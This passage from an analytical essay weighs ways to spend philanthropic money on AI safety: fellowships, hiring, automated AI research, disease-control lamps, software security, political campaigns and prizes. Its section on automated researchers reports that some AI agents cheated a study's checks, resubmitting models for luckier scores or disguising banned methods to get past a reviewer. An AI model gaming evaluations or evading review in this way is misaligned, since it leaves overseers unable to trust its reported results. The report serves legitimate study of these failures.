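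The critics are largely right about charity as a whole. Berger noted that the lower estimate of new giving is about as large as the 2025 cuts to American foreign aid, so donors could do a lot of good by replacing that aid. Reich suggested GiveDirectly for anyone unsure what to fund. Neither option would seem new to a technology founder, but both could absorb billions.

AI safety has fewer established groups that donors could be overlooking. The Counterfactual claims that the field could still spend billions immediately on media and political campaigns, because those industries already exist. The safety side spends very little on them now. The CAIS Action Fund, one of its lobbying groups, spent $310,000 in 2025, while the AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying. But a field's absorptive capacity is how much more it can spend before the quality of the spending falls sharply, and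 an advertising campaign can use up any sum without changing anyone's mind. A recent documentary about AI had an Oscar-winning director and good reviews, but sold only about 64,000 tickets in American cinemas. An initial $50 million for political work might achieve a great deal, but nobody has shown that a billion could be spent well.

Grantmakers' taste also affects which technical research gets funded. The critic who sent Coefficient the ten names thought it funded little work on the hardest parts of alignment because few of its grantmakers understood that work well. Mendel similarly said that gaps in his team's grants often exist because nobody has the time or the expertise to tell good proposals from bad ones. A colleague wrote that without Mendel, the team would have made fewer and worse grants in theory and in interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside. Coefficient would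 therefore probably gain more from a grantmaker who knows a neglected area than from one who shares its current staff's expertise.

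## Moving researchers and engineers into safety work

Grants for AI safety work mostly pay for staff, so the groups that receive them have to find people to hire. Many new hires come through training fellowships, which pair students and career changers with an experienced researcher for a few months. Others come from AI companies. But people also leave nonprofits and universities for those companies, which pay much more.

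### Training fellowships

MATS, which runs in Berkeley and London, publishes unusually detailed figures about its applicants. Anthropic runs a fellowship with its own staff as mentors. Constellation, a Berkeley research centre where people from many safety groups work, runs Astra. In 2026, Constellation and Kairos, a nonprofit that brings newcomers into the field, started the Generator Residency for generalists such as managers, event organisers and chiefs of staff.

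| Programme | Length | Intake | Applicants accepted | Stipend and computing per person | Where people went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks | About 120 per cohort | 5.7% | $27,000 | About 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | Over 200 since early 2025 | No figure | About $127,000 | Over 35% joined Anthropic |
| Astra | 5 months | No figure | No figure | $117,000 for technical fellows | Over 80% of the first cohort work full-time in AI safety |
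| Generator Residency | 3 months | 27 in the first cohort | No figure | $18,000, stipend only | Too early to know |

The outcomes are claims by the programmes themselves, from MATS, Anthropic and Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*. The costs are each programme's stipend and computing budget multiplied by its length. The true costs are higher because these figures leave out housing, travel, offices and mentors' time. Anthropic's programme costs nearly five times as much as MATS, mainly because its fellows get more computing power and a stipend of $3,850 a week (Built In, *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*).

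MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applications for summer 2026. Automated scoring cut these to 804, and mentors invited 519 people to an interview or a test task. MATS made 126 offers and waitlisted another 63 people.

Applications are a poor guide to who will do well. MATS (2026) found that applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows in three earlier cohorts. Scores on a coding test helped predict who got in but had almost no relation to those ratings. Only accepted applicants have ratings, so the test may still screen out weak applicants. Even so, some applicants MATS rejected at the last stage would probably have done as well as those it accepted.

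None of these figures show what the fellows would have done without the fellowship. Someone who wins one of 126 places is talented and already cares about AI safety, so she might have found a safety job anyway. Suppose a programme has 100 fellows and a direct cost of $2.7 million, and reports an 80% success rate because 80 of them go into safety work. If 50 of those 80 would have done so anyway, the programme moved 30 people at $90,000 each. If 75 would have, it moved five people at $540,000 each.

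A 2025 survey by MATS offers limited evidence of how the programme helped its alumni. Thirty-two respondents said it had improved their research or technical skills, 30 said it had strengthened their résumés, and 21 credited a mentor's reference. Better skills add something to the field, but a stronger résumé may only help someone win a job that another good applicant would have taken.

The survey's 123 respondents chose to take part, and MATS treats the results as an upper bound. The results are also hard to interpret because, according to the summary, 50 to 80% or more of respondents work at safety organisations, but the table gives at least 83% for every cohort. MATS could learn more by following the 63 people on its waiting list. Mentors ranked them only slightly below the people who got offers, so finding far fewer of them working in safety two years later would be good evidence that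 the fellowship matters.

Kairos runs SPAR, a part-time research programme, and supports university groups. It identified about 80 people who took full-time safety jobs after its programmes, and believes it was the main reason for a large fraction of them. There is some evidence for this, since many of them had been through no other programme. Coefficient Giving has now given Kairos $50 million for two years. If Kairos places 250 people in that time and half would have found safety jobs anyway, the grant will cost $400,000 per additional person.

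### People who leave AI companies

Former company staff have founded several important safety groups. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and started the Alignment Research Center, which later spun off the testing group METR. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, leads the AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*. He began working with two of his co-founders through Astra. Anthropic's founders also came from OpenAI, so a donor who funds departing staff should ask whether their new organisation might also build powerful models.

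Sampura Research, a nonprofit announced in August 2026, is a more typical case. Its co-founder Rishub Jain joined the safety team at Google DeepMind in 2023. The next year, he and his colleagues published a paper that found people and AI together were better at spotting weaknesses in models than AI alone. The improvement was modest, and some of the team lost interest. Jain left the team and continued the research in his own time, partly with his own money. He left Google DeepMind in May 2026.

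Jain asked Coefficient Giving for a small grant to cover research expenses, and its staff encouraged him to propose something bigger. Sampura has raised $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million pledged. Jain and Joshua Jacob, another former Google employee, want to build a "judge" that uses AI to look for unsafe behaviour and refers uncertain cases to a person. They will compare it with purely human and purely automated judges.

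This looks like a good use of a donor's money because DeepMind could have pursued the idea and chose not to. Sampura's comparison should show whether Jain's former colleagues were right that people add little. He accepts that AI may turn out to be the best judge of AI.

Sudden wealth could make such departures more common. An Anthropic engineer with $5 million after tax could spend $200,000 a year for 25 years without earning anything. She could take a job at a nonprofit, or start and fund her own research group. She could also retire, or stay at Anthropic because she enjoys the work and thinks she has more influence there.

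Anthropic's leaders seem worried about how IPO wealth will affect its staff. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that the company asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up AI for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Dario Amodei has reportedly expressed concern about keeping employees who are committed to the mission. Safety nonprofits would most like to hire these same employees, so they may compete with Anthropic for them.

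A higher salary won't do much to persuade someone who already has $5 million. She is more likely to move for an important project, good colleagues and enough computing power. Nobody knows yet how many people will leave, because the lock-up hasn't ended.

### Nonprofit and university staff who join the companies

Anthropic also recruits through its fellowship. If 35% of its 200 fellows have joined the company, it has hired about 70 people after watching their work for months. OpenAI runs a safety fellowship too, with desks at Constellation. MATS lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI first among the places its alumni work, before government institutes and nonprofits.

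Most of these people still work on safety, but some don't. In an older survey, MATS found three alumni who said they worked on AI capabilities. Two of them were on Anthropic's pretraining team, which carries out the first and largest stage of a model's training.

Universities have been losing researchers to AI companies for longer. OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta have offered leading researchers up to five times their university salaries, according to The Counterfactual. Funders lose people too, including Karnofsky, who left Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic.

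Some of this movement is good for safety. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They said that building safety methods into a company's products means improving one kind of behaviour without making others worse, and that people can learn this only inside the companies. But donors who pay to train someone for Anthropic are covering a recruitment cost for a company worth over $1 trillion. They would do better to fund fellowships that mostly supply nonprofits and governments, and let the companies pay to train their own recruits.

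### What it would cost to match company pay

The table shows the pay gap, with stipends converted to yearly rates.

| Position | Pay per year |
|---|---|
| Senior researcher at a leading AI company | $500,000 to $1 million |
| Staff software engineer at Anthropic | $320,000 to $405,000, plus shares |
| Senior manager at Kairos, San Francisco Bay Area | Up to $270,000 |
| Senior manager at Kairos, lowest-cost locations | $140,000 to $195,000 |
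| Anthropic fellow | About $200,000 |
| Astra fellow | About $101,000 |
| Generator resident | $72,000, plus housing |
| MATS fellow | About $65,000, plus housing and meals |

The Counterfactual gives the top figure without a source, but the figure fits Anthropic's pay once shares are included. An Anthropic fellow earns as much as many experienced people at nonprofits.

The Counterfactual proposes paying senior researchers company rates to move into safety work. The next table estimates the yearly cost of hiring 500 of them. The lower computing figure is what Anthropic and Astra give their fellows. The higher computing figure and the support costs are assumptions.

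| Yearly cost | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|
| Pay at $500,000 or $1 million each | $250 million | $500 million |
| Computing at $15,000 or $50,000 a month each | $90 million | $300 million |
| One support worker for every four researchers, at $200,000 | $25 million | $25 million |
| Total | $365 million | $825 million |

Even the lower total is about two thirds of what donors gave the whole field in 2025, but AI donors could afford it. About $3.8 billion, a twentieth of the Anthropic employees' pledges and the company's match, would pay for the cheaper version for about ten years or the more expensive one for four to five.

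Matching a salary may not be enough, however. Suppose Anthropic hired a researcher in March 2025 and promised her $400,000 of shares a year, valued at the price investors were then paying. At the listing price, each year's shares are worth nearly $6 million. No nonprofit could sensibly replace that, so recruiters should approach people like her once they have earned most of their shares, or look for researchers who joined later.

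High salaries would also raise the cost of employing the researchers already in the field. There were about 600 technical researchers in 2025. If they earn $200,000 on average and their employers had to raise that to $500,000, the field would spend another $180 million a year on the same researchers. The AI companies would replace most of the people they lost, so the plan would do little to slow them down.

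A smaller plan would probably achieve more per dollar. Paying 50 research leaders $1 million each, and five colleagues for each leader $250,000 each, would cost $112.5 million a year. Adding computing for all 300 people at the fellows' rate would bring the total to about $167 million. The highest pay would go to people who can supervise others, who are especially scarce.

### Hobbhahn's argument that talent outgrew the jobs

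In 2023, Marius Hobbhahn argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that the field already had too few places and was wasting most of its talent. He had recently founded the testing group Apollo Research, and estimated from his own hiring and other groups' rejections that there were 2 to 20 times as many suitable people as places. The lower figure was for people who could contribute within a month, and the higher one for those who would need up to six months and decent mentoring. He acknowledged that he had no formal method.

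Hobbhahn proposed starting more organisations. He thought failures would do little harm, because most of the staff couldn't otherwise have worked in the field and could join another group afterwards. He suggested giving teams of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 each for a year. Critics replied that good mentors and research plans were scarcer than organisations. Hobbhahn answered that people learn to lead research by trying it, and that many capable mentors were stuck in company jobs where they taught few newcomers.

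The number of applicants has grown a lot since then. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows completed applications rising from 878 in one earlier cohort to 2,210 in summer 2026. SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. These totals exaggerate the surplus, since many people apply to several programmes and Kairos says a lot of the new applications are weaker. A better guide is the number of people MATS mentors wanted to interview or test, which was 519, or about four for every offer. That ratio is within Hobbhahn's range, though these offers were for fellowship places rather than jobs.

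His claim therefore still seems right about junior researchers, but the 2025 interviews by MATS suggest that it doesn't apply to senior ones. Organisations with money to hire turned juniors away because they had too few senior staff to supervise them. They also expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, as AI takes over more of it. Experienced engineers get more from AI tools because they notice when the code is badly designed. This makes Hobbhahn's advice to fund a team of juniors riskier, unless someone on the team can judge the work.

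Hobbhahn was also confident that operations staff, who run an organisation day to day, were easy to find. By spring 2026 Kairos and Constellation were calling generalists one of the field's largest talent gaps. They run a programme for generalists, so they have an interest in saying this, but it makes sense that a field with more money and more new groups needs more managers.

*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the projects of the first Generator residents. One designed a course for new managers after interviewing more than ten of them, and another recruited staff for a new organisation. Many of the others worked on bringing in more people, through a talent directory, university groups and a weekend for 40 champion debaters. The managers' course may be the most useful of these, because extra recruits don't help if nobody has time to supervise them.

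### Paying for AI labour instead

If experienced people are so scarce and expensive, donors could buy research from AI systems. The best evidence that this can work comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study that Chen carried out as an Anthropic fellow. It gave AI agents ten known faults to reduce in small, freely available models:

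- agreeing with a user's false belief
- obeying harmful requests disguised to get past safeguards
- following instructions hidden in documents or other data
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- revealing private information
- exploiting loopholes in a goal
- hiding uncertainty

For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 read the existing research and proposed training methods. They could train a model for about 30 minutes on one high-end chip, look at its scores and try again, for up to 48 hours. They shared their results with each other.

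Each fault had three to five tests. A method's score on each test was the share of the gap between the model's starting result and a perfect result that it closed. Raising a model from 60% to 80%, for example, closes half of the gap. The researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method that closes 90% of the gap on one test and none on another scores zero. They also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

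The agents' top method also beat the untrained model on all ten faults in a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and mostly held up in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

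Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The people had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero. People would surely have done better if they could have run an experiment and fixed their mistakes. The study shows that agents can do a lot of useful trial and error cheaply, but not that they have better ideas than experienced researchers.

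An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, whereas the human researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960. If renting a chip costs $4 an hour, 150 half-hour training runs add $300, for a total of about $1,260. Paying one person to develop an idea for eight hours costs about the same, $1,200, and that doesn't include testing it.

The researchers also confirmed that agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but some had disguised banned methods to get them past a reviewer. None of the methods that the study reported as its best came from cheating. An agent that tried harder to hide its cheating might not have been caught.

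In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 had used that same audit to improve its data, and the audit covered only the ten faults, so the two versions may differ more in other ways.

All of this depends on having a good test, but much alignment research requires judgement, such as deciding whether the evidence shows that a new kind of model is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI agents could produce a convincing answer with a serious mistake that neither people nor other agents notice, even if the agents weren't trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then release a dangerous model in the belief that it was safe.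 Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that requires judgement, which includes some of the most important problems in the field.

Donors should therefore spend more on computing, but they would still need to pay salaries. At $1,260 a run, $1 million would pay for nearly 800 runs. If a researcher spent one day checking the best method from each run, the work would take her more than three years. At $150 an hour, her time would cost about as much as the runs. There also aren't 800 known faults with reliable tests, so people would first have to find new faults and work out how to measure them.

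AI companies already have commercial reasons to fix many of the ten faults, since customers don't want a chatbot that invents facts or leaks private data. A donor would add more by paying people to build tests for dangers that companies neglect, and then giving them a large computing budget to search for solutions. For $1 million a year, she could hire one senior researcher at the lower company rate and have $500,000 left for computing, nearly three times a fellow's computing budget.

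## Defensive projects proposed for the money

Salaries and AI agents could use up hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but AI donors may have billions to give. Several people have therefore proposed much larger projects, from cleaning the air in schools to rewriting the software hospitals use.

### Buterin's case for defence

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), whose gift of crypto tokens still supports FLI, gives a general argument for choosing such projects. He wants people to speed up technologies that protect, ahead of those that help attackers. The "d" stands for defensive, but also for decentralised and democratic. He thinks that in a world where attack is easy, either disasters keep happening or someone offers protection and never gives up power.

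He applies this to AI by asking how an AI system could take over the world. It might hack computers, release a plague, or persuade people to trust it and distrust each other. Cyber defence, protection against disease and better ways to check information would each block one of these routes whoever built the system, while alignment research protects people only from systems whose developers use it.

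A weakness of these projects is that many tools can be used for both attack and defence. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* describes how AI models have become extremely good at finding unknown flaws in software, including some of the best-protected systems. A defender who finds a flaw has to fix it and get everyone to install the fix, while an attacker needs only one machine without it.

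Buterin proposes building tools that are naturally better at protecting than at destroying. A donor can test a tool by asking whether an attacker would gain anything from owning it. Air filters for schools pass easily because nobody can use them to attack a city. A model that searches for software flaws fails the test unless defenders get it well before attackers do.

Buterin took more seriously an objection from some people in AI safety, who told him that good defences take decades to build while the most dangerous AI may be only a few years away, so governments must also slow AI down. He suggested that courts could hold people liable for harm done with AI, including the owners of any equipment that an AI system hijacks. That would give every hospital and laboratory a reason to secure its machines. If liability weren't enough, governments could require industrial AI chips to stop working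 unless several international bodies all approved them every week. Withholding approval could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. He admitted that both measures would only delay dangerous AI, because in five years a laptop may be able to do what takes a supercomputer today.

Buterin's own spending has been much smaller than his ambitions. TodayOnChain reported that he had set aside crypto worth about $45 million for secure, open technology, from operating systems to biotech. Live Bitcoin News reported in *Vitalik Backs PopVax's Open-Source COVID Vaccine Push* that his fund Balvi had also backed a COVID vaccine with a published recipe, and that the vaccine was heading for clinical trials in Australia.

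### Ending airborne disease

In spring 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $20,000 in prizes for essays on one of four questions about AI, including what the OpenAI Foundation should do with its fortune. He wrote in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* that nobody seemed to have a concrete idea. Entrants had to explain how the money would achieve something, not just name an important cause.

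Patel received more than 600 essays across the four questions and gave first prize to Jassi Pannu, who works on pandemic preparedness at Johns Hopkins University. She proposes that the foundation spend $40 billion to $60 billion over ten years on stopping diseases from spreading through the air. Her main tool is lamps that emit far-UVC, ultraviolet light that kills microbes at wavelengths she describes as safe for people. The lamps should work against any airborne pathogen, including one an attacker designed with AI.

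| Stage | Years | Cost | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials and safety studies | 1 to 3 | $5bn | Lamps cut transmission by more than 30% in real buildings |
| Promises to buy lamps | 1 to 5 | $15bn | $30bn to $50bn of private investment follows |
| Installation in hospitals, schools, airports and workplaces | 2 to 7 | $15bn to $25bn | Transmission falls by at least 40% in three OECD countries |
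| Public campaign and training for future officials | 1 to 10 | $3bn to $5bn | Governments take over the buying |

The stages total $38 billion to $50 billion, somewhat less than her headline range. Even the cheapest stage would cost more than twenty times what the foundation's AI Resilience programme had announced by October for all its work. The promises would cover 11.1 million lamps, which works out at about $1,350 each. By year ten, she wants seasonal flu to kill 60% fewer people and a new respiratory disease to be a tenth as likely to become a pandemic.

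Her best argument is that the lamps would be worth having even if nobody ever made a dangerous virus. She estimates that ending flu and similar infections would add more than $1 trillion a year to the world economy. The project should therefore appeal to donors who disagree about AI, unlike most work on AI's dangers, which is useful only if the dangers are real.

She compares it with the eradication of smallpox. Edward Jenner showed in 1796 that vaccination worked, but the campaign that wiped out the disease didn't start until 1967 and then took about ten years. She blames the delay on a lack of political will. The comparison makes the case for the lamps look stronger than it is, because Jenner had shown that his vaccine protected people, whereas no large trial has yet shown how much far-UVC reduces disease. Her plan budgets $5 billion to find out, and starts installing lamps in hospitals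 a year before that work ends.

The results Pannu hopes for would also stop some diseases and only slow others. Someone with seasonal flu infects roughly 1.3 other people. If lamps prevented 30% of those infections, the number would fall to 0.9 and outbreaks would die out. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, each infected person infected closer to 3 others, so the same lamps would reduce the number to 2.1 and the disease would keep spreading. Stopping it would require preventing more than two thirds of infections, and people would still infect each other at home, where Pannu doesn't plan to install anything. Slowing the spread would still be very valuable because it would give a country more time to make vaccines. Starting from one case, the tenth round of infection would produce about 1,700 new cases instead of 59,000.

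Nikhil Dominic, a philosophy student who answered the same question, raises a broader objection in *More Answers to the Dwarkesh AI Essay Competition*, arguing that private giving can't replace a capable state and that American philanthropy could never have built China's high-speed railways. Pannu largely agrees. The last stage of her plan would pay to train thousands of people who would move into government, and the foundation would step back once the pilot projects succeeded. That makes the plan more realistic, but its success would then depend on governments that could lose interest.

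Pannu would put Jacob Swett, the director of the nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity, in charge of the $5 billion research stage. She sits on Blueprint's board. Swett may be the best candidate, but a funder should have people with no ties to Blueprint check that choice.

### Media and politics

The Counterfactual's plan, *How to actually spend billions on AI safety*, began as an entry for the same contest. It argues that research can't absorb the money because only a few thousand people work on AI's risks. It adds that better alignment wouldn't prevent harm from AI that works as intended, for example in choosing military targets, but a law might.

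One proposal would fund films, national advertising, groups that bring different campaigns together, lobbying and election spending. Existing film producers, advertising agencies and campaign staff would do most of the work, and their costs are easy to find. A blockbuster costs $200 million to $300 million to make and market, and a 30-second Super Bowl advertisement costs $10 million. Barack Obama's 2012 campaign spent $1.1 billion.

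The plan tries to make people care more about an issue on which most already agree. According to The Counterfactual, 73% of Americans support safety rules. Yet in a Yale poll from spring 2026, voters placed AI near the bottom of 30 issues, at 24%, compared with 84% for the cost of living. A rise in that 24% would be a reasonable early sign of success, and new laws would be a later one. One encouraging precedent is *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war that Ronald Reagan said had influenced his thinking on disarmament.

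Spending billions would probably still be excessive. The Counterfactual counts a $125 million election fund that it links to OpenAI and $65 million that Meta is spending on state elections, in addition to the industry's $105 million of federal lobbying. A safety campaign with $1 billion would have more than three times this combined total. It could match the industry with about $300 million, and the benefit of spending the other $700 million is much less clear.

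An obvious criticism is that this is astroturfing, or paying to make a cause look popular. The proposal's defence is that the anger already exists. Parents are worried about chatbots, workers about their jobs, and residents near data centres about pollution. The campaign would also publish its donors' names. That answers the charge of deception, but politicians could still satisfy all of these groups with laws on child safety and pollution, and do nothing about the most powerful models. A coalition built around other grievances may not fight for the laws its donors care about most.

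American charities can't support candidates and can do only limited lobbying, so money in a donor-advised fund can't pay for the election spending. Neither can Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, so employees would have to use their own taxed income. The author conceded in the contest entry that whether anyone running the OpenAI Foundation would be allowed to do this "is a different question".

A reader sensibly suggested that the author start by asking a funder for $1 million, then test which messages work and return six months later with a plan for $100 million.

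### Software and infrastructure

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has published two plans for securing software that everyone depends on. About 70% of the code in commercial software comes from open-source libraries, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain.

IFP's *Operation Patchlight* (2025) asks for $2.4 billion over three years. Nonprofits would get $1.4 billion to use AI to find and repair flaws in the most important software libraries, with funding rising from $100 million in the first year to $1 billion in the third. The other $1 billion would go to groups that build AI tools for the staff of hospitals, power plants and water utilities. The US government would coordinate the work, and philanthropists and companies could share the cost. IFP also wants AI companies to provide $1 billion a year of free or cheap AI access for five years, though it accepts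 that this would cost them much less than $1 billion. OpenAI's cyber credits are a version of this idea.

Finding flaws isn't enough if hospitals are slow to install the repairs. According to IFP, American hospitals take an average of 491 days to install critical security updates on their equipment. If an AI model finds a flaw today and someone repairs it tomorrow, attackers who study the repair could have more than a year to use the flaw against the average hospital. IFP proposes an AI assistant that would help hospitals' few technicians install updates without breaking other systems. A good measure of its success would be how much the 491-day average falls.

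The second plan aims to remove a whole class of security flaws at once. IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025) proposes spending $100 million to rewrite 100 million lines of old code in Rust, a programming language that prevents programs from misusing a computer's memory. Memory mistakes cause about 70% of the security flaws in code written in the older languages C and C++. A dedicated nonprofit would finish the work by 2030. It would measure how many libraries it had rewritten, how many organisations used the new versions and how much security had improved.

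The plan budgets $1 per line, which leaves little time for checking the code. IFP expects about 70% of the money, or $70 million, to go on staff. At $250,000 per person per year, that buys 280 person-years of work. Even if staff did nothing but review code, each would have to review about 1,600 lines every working day. Nobody can check security code carefully at that speed, so the project depends on automated tests.

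IFP estimates that the project would save about $2 billion. It assumes that each flaw costs $3,000 to fix and that one in 200 leads to an incident costing $4.8 million, which adds an average of $24,000 per flaw. If there is one flaw per thousand lines of code and 70% of flaws are memory mistakes, the savings come to $1.9 billion. If the code had a tenth as many flaws, the project would save less than twice its cost but would probably still be worth doing.

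IFP concedes that attackers would turn to other methods, such as tricking staff, and that many organisations might never install the new versions. It proposes involving the volunteers early and helping them switch. They may need a lot of help, since few programmers know Rust well. daily.dev's *AI code transforms C to Rust for safer software* reports that AI tools can reliably translate programs of up to 5,000 lines if someone supervises them. The article also lists finding the $100 million as a challenge.

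Companies have since promised far more money for open-source security than IFP requested. Flynn's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* announced a combined $12.5 million from Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but in mid-2026 IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat promised $5 billion and 20,000 engineers. Days later the security company Chainguard added $50 million and 100 engineers, according to Tech Newsday's *Chainguard joins push to protect open-source software from AI-powered vulnerability hunting* (2026). Much of this will probably go on the companies' own staff and the software their customers use, so donors should concentrate on neglected libraries and on places like rural hospitals that no company expects to profit from.

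Attackers' tools are also improving quickly. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute said that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cyberattack test, a simulated company network that took five months to build. One model needed just over five hours. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* adds that the network had no human defenders and that the models ran without their usual safeguards, so a real attack would be harder. Even so, a plan that reaches full strength in its third year may be too slow.

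### Alignment research on a large scale

A government or foundation could set up a large alignment laboratory, with its own computing power, to work on making AI systems want to behave well, which none of the plans above would do. Paying 500 researchers enough to attract senior people from AI companies would cost $365 million to $825 million a year. The Counterfactual also calls for computing clusters reserved for safety work, despite its doubts about research.

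Britain's Safeguarded AI programme shows how quickly progress in AI can overtake public research. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds high-risk research, backs it with £59 million. The programme began in mid-2024 and aimed to let powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper", which would check mathematically that the AI's actions were safe. Some teams would build the tools, others would train AI systems to use them, and others would test them in industry. Nine teams took on the industrial uses, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One wanted to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's power grid.

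In November 2025 ARIA dropped the part of the programme that would have trained AI systems. David Dalrymple, who then ran the programme, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary models would soon be able to use the tools anyway, and he had come to think he would probably reject every team that applied. He and his managers stopped the selection shortly before applications closed.

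His successor, Nora Ammann, set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. She moved the £18 million for training AI systems into the tools, gave up on early international agreement to use gatekeepers, and now aims to make society more resilient. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the programme cancelled its second round of industrial projects and is instead spending £22 million on eight cyber defence projects, about £2.75 million each. They include ways to contain AI agents and to protect code on millions of Android devices. The programme ends in 2027.

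ARIA deserves credit for stopping so quickly, which many public bodies would have found hard. But the original plan lasted less than a year and a half in a programme of about three and a half years. A public alignment laboratory should therefore avoid training specialised models that companies will soon surpass. It should instead study the companies' own models, if they let it, and buy computing for experiments.

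The work that ARIA kept does look promising. In November 2026, Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove mathematically that parts of the Signal messaging protocol have key security properties, which took four weeks. The proof doesn't cover the whole app, and it built on earlier work by Signal's developers, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*. DeepMind hasn't said what the project cost.

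A funder could announce a large prize and let others organise the work, rather than run a laboratory itself. *Pulling on AI safety with money*, another entry for Patel's contest, suggests first spending a few million dollars on deciding what to reward. Experts would propose goals and put a price on each, such as $1.2 billion for automating circuit tracing (working out which parts of an AI model produce a given answer). Investors could then fund teams in return for a share of the winnings, so that researchers wouldn't have to work unpaid.

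Bad rules can ruin a prize. In one contest run by XPRIZE, a foundation that organises prize competitions, the rules changed midway and many teams dropped out. Several remaining teams met the published targets, but the judges marked them down on subjective grounds and nobody won the grand prize. *What’s an AI alignment result or product that would make sense*, a forum discussion of a possible $1 billion prize, also warns that setting the goal and judging entries would take a lot of work.

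A reader of the contest entry objected that most alignment problems have no reliable measure of success, and that AI agents can already work on the ones that do. The author answered that agents are good at problems where they can see their score improve step by step, while prizes suit problems where everyone can recognise success but nobody knows how to achieve it, such as building a model with mathematically proven properties. The reply is fair but applies to only a small part of the field.

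### A sample budget of $10 billion

The table divides $10 billion among these plans over five years. It uses costs from the plans wherever possible, but the sizes of the projects are illustrative.

| Project | Basis for the cost | Cost over five years | What runs out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials of far-UVC lamps | 30% of Pannu's research stage | $1.5bn | People who can run large trials |
| Lamps | 1.1 million at $1,350 each | $1.5bn | Permission from regulators and building owners |
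| Open-source repairs and tools for utilities | IFP's full request | $2.4bn | People to check and install repairs |
| Rewriting old code | 100 million lines at $1 each | $0.1bn | People who know Rust |
| Mathematical proofs for software | 100 projects at ARIA's average, about $3.7m | $0.4bn | People trained in the method |
| Alignment laboratory | 500 researchers at the lower rate | $1.8bn | People |
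| One alignment prize | The suggested value of automated circuit tracing | $1.2bn | People who can set and judge the goal |
| Media and politics | Two films at $250m, ten Super Bowl adverts and $100m a year of lobbying | $1.1bn | Permission under charity law |

The budget comes to $2 billion a year, slightly more than Manifund expects all donors to give to AI safety in 2026. Projects worth $7.4 billion would run short of people first, and the projects that make up the other $2.6 billion would need permission that money can't buy directly.

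The shortages would be severe. The field has roughly 600 technical researchers, and a laboratory that hired 500 of them would empty most other groups, so it would have to recruit from companies and universities instead. ARIA has funded eight cyber projects, and the budget pays for 100. Chainguard's pledge works out at $500,000 per engineer. At that rate, IFP's repair programme could pay for 600 engineers in its second year and 2,000 in its third, before computing costs. IBM and others would be trying to hire the same people.

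The laboratory would run out of computing before other resources only if it tried to train a leading model of its own. The lower rate includes $90 million a year for computing. At $4 per chip per hour, that would keep about 2,600 high-end chips running all year, which is plenty for experiments on existing models but far too few to compete with OpenAI.

A donor could reduce the risk by funding the lamp trials and the code rewriting first, because they would show whether the larger projects deserve more money. The donor could wait for the trial results before paying for the 1.1 million lamps. If the trials failed, the donor would still have $1.5 billion for something else.

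Some uses of money need few staff. Pathways AI's *Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation*, another contest entry, suggests that the foundation back insurance against AI disasters, since many insurers don't yet sell it. For example, if a hospital bought $100 million of cover against an AI-enabled cyberattack, the insurer would pay the first $20 million of any loss and the foundation would pay the rest, so the insurer could afford to offer the policy. The foundation could also require hospitals to install security updates within, say, 30 days, which might help more than giving them another tool.

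The foundation would be a risky backer while it held mostly OpenAI stock, because a disaster large enough to trigger many claims would probably also lower the stock's price. Before selling the first policy, the foundation would have to sell enough shares to cover the largest loss it had promised to pay, and keep the money in safe assets.

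## Safety companies and the investors behind them

Every plan in that budget relies on gifts, but companies could do some of the same work with money from investors and customers. Investors have far more to spend than donors. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's count of 29 new AI laboratories that together raised $23 billion in two years, more than six times the AI safety funding that Manifund's database records since 2007. These laboratories mainly build AI, but a safety company with a convincing plan can approach the same investors.

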